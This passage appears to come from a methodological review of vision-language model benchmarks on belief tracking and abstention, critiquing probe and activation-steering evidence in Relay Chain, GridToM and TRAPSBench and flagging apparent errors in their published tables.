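| when the traveller crosses within sight | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Majumdar and colleagues call the first pattern a constant prior, the second a world-state tracker and the last belief-conditional. A model that used only a visibility cue would produce the third pattern, which would look identical to the last without counter scenarios.

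The models' actual accuracies for the first lever-holder, in the same order, were as follows.

| Model | Belief question | Action question | Knowledge question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 100 / 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 48 / 100 |
| Gemma-4 | 100 / 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 59 / 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 100 / 0 / 57 / 52 | 0 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 89 / 51 / 48 / 52 |
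| InternVL2.5 | 84 / 0 / 95 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 99 / 89 / 0 / 93 |

On the belief question, the answers from Qwen2-VL and Gemma-4 always match the event, and those from InternVL2.5 nearly always do. LLaVA-NeXT's answers match only some of the time, because it often reports a crossing that never happened. On the action question, all four models always advise against releasing.

On the knowledge question, InternVL2.5 answered "yes" almost only when the traveller crossed within sight. These answers would be right for the belief question, which it got wrong when asked directly. Its answers to the knowledge question therefore combine the event with the layout (or with a caption that describes both), and this evidence does not depend on a probe.

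The uniform answers on the action question make the steering result hard to interpret. Majumdar and colleagues' table shows that the unsteered answers are uniform for both lever-holders in all four models, although their text calls them mixed and concludes that the model was not already stuck on one answer. Suppose steering adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. If the log-odds start at −1, the probability of "yes" rises from 27% to 88% and the answer changes. If they start at −6, the probability rises from 0.2% to 4.7% and the answer stays the same, even though the log-odds rose by the same amount. Publishing the change in log-odds would show whether this happened.

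The traveller would be a better test because its recommended actions seem to vary. Gemma-4 scored 100 / 0 / 100 / 100 on these actions. If the right answer in a counter scenario is to wait, as the rules of the task suggest, Gemma-4 recommends continuing exactly when the event happens. Steering raised accuracy for the traveller by at most four points, averaged over three seeds. But individual answers can change without changing accuracy, and Majumdar and colleagues report the share of changed answers only for the first lever-holder.

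### Flipped questions, a removed direction and other prompts

Majumdar and colleagues also asked whether the protagonist should *not* release. This flipped question can distinguish a model that always says "no" from one that always recommends holding. The first would answer "no" to both questions, which means recommending release on the flipped one. The second would switch from "no" to "yes".

The published results are difficult to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The gap, near-lever accuracy minus far-lever accuracy, was +86.5 points for Qwen2-VL on the original question and +82.4 on the flipped one. It was +73.0 and +85.1 for Gemma-4, and +63.5 and +35.1 for LLaVA-NeXT. InternVL2.5 is missing. A model that always advises "don't release" should produce a negative gap, because that advice is right more often for far levers, and a perfect reasoner should produce no gap. Yet Majumdar and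 colleagues describe the Qwen2-VL and Gemma-4 results as the pattern of an "oracle". If the gap instead measures how often a model recommends the action, both models base their recommendations on the layout, which contradicts the main result.

Another control shrinks the belief direction:

$$z \leftarrow z - c\,\sigma\,(u\cdot z)\,u$$

This multiplies the part of $z$ along $u$ by $1-c\sigma$. Setting $c=1$ removes that part exactly only if $\sigma=1$, although Majumdar and colleagues describe it as standard removal. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, it removes a fifth of that part, and if $\sigma$ is 2, it reverses the sign. They tried $c$ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and the gap on the action question stayed flat while the gap on the belief question moved towards chance. This agrees with the steering result but has the same weakness, since a model with a strong preference for "don't release" would keep giving that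 answer whether or not it used belief.

Finally, they tried 12 prompts, including step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and explicit costs. They had preregistered the criterion that accuracy for a lever-holder must exceed 50% in both layouts. They conclude that no prompt makes the action depend on belief, although five of the 96 lever-holder tests met the criterion.

In one of the five, Gemma-4 scored 70% for near levers and 86% for far ones when the prompt penalized both releasing too early and holding too long. A third of these cases were counter scenarios, so Gemma-4 must have recommended releasing in at least 55% of cases with a crossing within sight and at most 21% of those with a crossing out of sight. Majumdar and colleagues discount the result because accuracy was not higher for near levers, but a model that was always right would be equally accurate in both layouts. The captions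 may have revealed who could see the gate. Even so, the result shows that the layout can influence Gemma-4's recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with a "structural" failure.

### If the direction encodes something other than belief

If the belief direction mainly encodes fog, the steering result shows that a signal for blacked-out frames does not change the recommended action, and there is little reason to expect it to. The same applies if the direction mainly encodes the presence of an ignorance clause.

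Visibility is different, because a lever-holder who cannot see the gate should keep holding the lever. If the direction encodes whether the protagonist can see the gate, the conclusion becomes that a visibility cue does not drive action. That would still be a shortcoming in a cooperative model, and it is close to what Majumdar and colleagues measured, since their belief question is about sight. But a model could have this shortcoming without representing any belief.

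One finding does not depend on what the probe detects. When the traveller crossed, Qwen2-VL and Gemma-4 always answered the knowledge question correctly for the first lever-holder, yet they recommended the same action in both layouts. These models can give the right answer about what someone knows and still recommend an action that does not reflect it. The reason is not yet known. The standard question did not mention the consequences of releasing too early or too late, so a general preference for caution could produce the same recommendations.

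The probe is needed to support the claim that the unused information is a representation of belief and that the fault lies in the connection between this representation and the action.

Majumdar and colleagues' best reply is that the direction cannot merely reflect cues in the training pairs, because steering along it changes about 30 to 40% of the knowledge answers. The scene and caption stay the same during steering, so there is no obvious reason why a direction that only detected fog or the clause would affect these answers. They can add that probe accuracy held up in Arm B, which had no fog or one-sided clause, though the probe was retrained there and may have used other cues.

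This reply makes a pure fog detector less plausible, but a visibility cue would affect the same answers. The details also fit poorly with a direction that means "the protagonist saw it". Pushing a model along such a direction should make it more willing to say that the lever-holder can tell, which would raise accuracy for near levers and lower it for far ones. The published average and gap give the following changes in knowledge accuracy from $\alpha=-10$ to $\alpha=+10$.

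| Model | Near lever | Far lever |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | +22 points | 0 |
| Gemma-4 | +10 points | −50 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT | +33 points | +47 points |
| InternVL2.5 | −25 points | −28 points |

Only Gemma-4 shows the expected pattern. The same kind of direction made LLaVA-NeXT more accurate in both layouts and InternVL2.5 less accurate in both. A direction that means "this statement is correct" does not clearly predict these results either.

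None of the four ablations is compared with steering of equal strength along a random direction, which would show how much of the change comes from the strength alone. The closest control is a check on CLEVR, a set of images of simple objects. In that check, steering along the direction for shape raised Gemma-4's accuracy on counting questions from 20% to 80%, while steering along the direction for counting raised it only to 46%. This shows that the steering code works, but also that steering can change answers for reasons unrelated to what the direction supposedly encodes.

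### GridToM's steering gains

Li and colleagues used essentially the same formula for a different purpose. They pushed activations towards the "belief true" side of their probes to improve the models' answers to GridToM's own questions. The table gives accuracy with video and captions, before and after steering.

| Model and question | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
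| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, first-order | 53.2 → 63.8% | 42.8 → 51.6% | 0.8 → 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, first-order | 26.6 → 60.4% | 97.0 → 97.4% | 23.6 → 31.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, second-order | 48.7 → 61.1% | 39.8 → 42.2% | 0.2 → 10.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, second-order | 64.3 → 75.1% | 37.8 → 46.6% | 15.4 → 24.2% |

The largest gain, Qwen2-VL's rise in true-belief accuracy from 26.6% to 60.4%, is probably a mistake. A model that gets 60.4% of the true-belief versions and 97.4% of the false-belief versions right must get both right in at least 57.8% of stories, but the table has 31.2%. If the other two figures are correct, true-belief accuracy can be at most 33.8%. The printed gain is also 33.8 points, so someone may have added the final accuracy to the baseline. The real gain would then be 7.2 points, in line with the 7.6-point rise in stories with both versions right.

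LLaVA-NeXT-Video's gains are more informative. Before steering, it named the same room in both versions of nearly every story. Afterwards, it got both versions right in 110 of the 500 stories and both wrong in 33, so its answers had come to depend on either whether the door was open or the words that say so.

Steering improved LLaVA-NeXT-Video on both false belief and true belief. A direction that encoded only masking would not obviously do this, because it might push the model towards "the yellow agent missed the move", which would help on false belief and hurt on true belief. The second-order results are further evidence against masking, because steering still helped even though Li and colleagues did not change the view within the second-order training pairs.

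A general signal for "this statement fits the story" would also explain the gains, because it could help the model choose the right room without representing anyone's perspective. Li and colleagues found that steering towards the protagonist's perspective worked better than steering towards the omniscient one, which favours their interpretation. But they also report that steering strength and the number of heads changed performance by up to 10% on average. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's first-order gains are about that size, so it matters whether they chose these settings on the test stories.

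### TRAPSBench: transfer as a control

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, August 2026) makes a similar claim about a different ability, arguing that VLMs internally register when a question has no answerable outcome but respond anyway. The benchmark contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. In some pairs, the control video shows enough to answer the question, while the "void" video does not, because a wall hides the outcome or the video stops too early. In others, the video stays the same but the question is changed to an unanswerable one, such as a question about a ball that does not exist.

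The models often failed to abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 30% of void items, but on 83% when the prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

Their probes face the same problem as GridToM's, since a wall is as easy to detect as masking. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge this. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of scene separated void from control videos perfectly from the first layer, which they attribute to the visible difference. Shuffling the labels brought the score down to chance, so that control would not have revealed the problem. They therefore rely on other controls:

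- **Transfer.** They train a probe on one kind of scene and test it on another. A probe trained on walls and tested on unanswerable questions about unchanged videos cannot succeed by detecting a wall. It scored between 0.86 and 0.88 in three models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.
- **Wrong answers only.** They repeat the transfer tests using only void items that the model answered when it should have abstained. Average scores fell by at most 0.03 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.11 in Gemma 4, so the probes were not merely detecting an abstention that was already under way.

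The controls are imperfect. Pramono and colleagues report each transfer's score at its best layer, which they chose using the test labels, and this inflates the scores. Some transfers also came close to chance. But testing transfer between kinds of scene addresses the confound directly, because a cue that exists in only one kind cannot help in the other.

In their steering tests, they computed the average difference between void and control activations in one dataset and added it at a single layer while the model answered questions from another. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on answerable videos rose from 11% to 54%. With the standard prompt, the same kind of steering raised it only from 0% to 1%. The direction can therefore produce abstention, so its failure under the standard prompt reflects something about that prompt. Relay Chain has no comparable positive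 result, since no direction reliably changed the model's answer about what the lever-holder should do.

The effect of the prompt varied between models. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which both teams tested, steering raised abstention from 13% to 50% even with the standard prompt. Pramono and colleagues also concede that a direction might encode a general hedging style instead of a judgment about the evidence.

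In a similar transfer test for Relay Chain, researchers could train the belief probe on pairs that differ only in fog and test it on pairs that differ only in the caption. A probe that detects only fog would fail on the caption pairs, but one that detects whether the protagonist can see the gate could still pass, because both kinds of pair convey that information.
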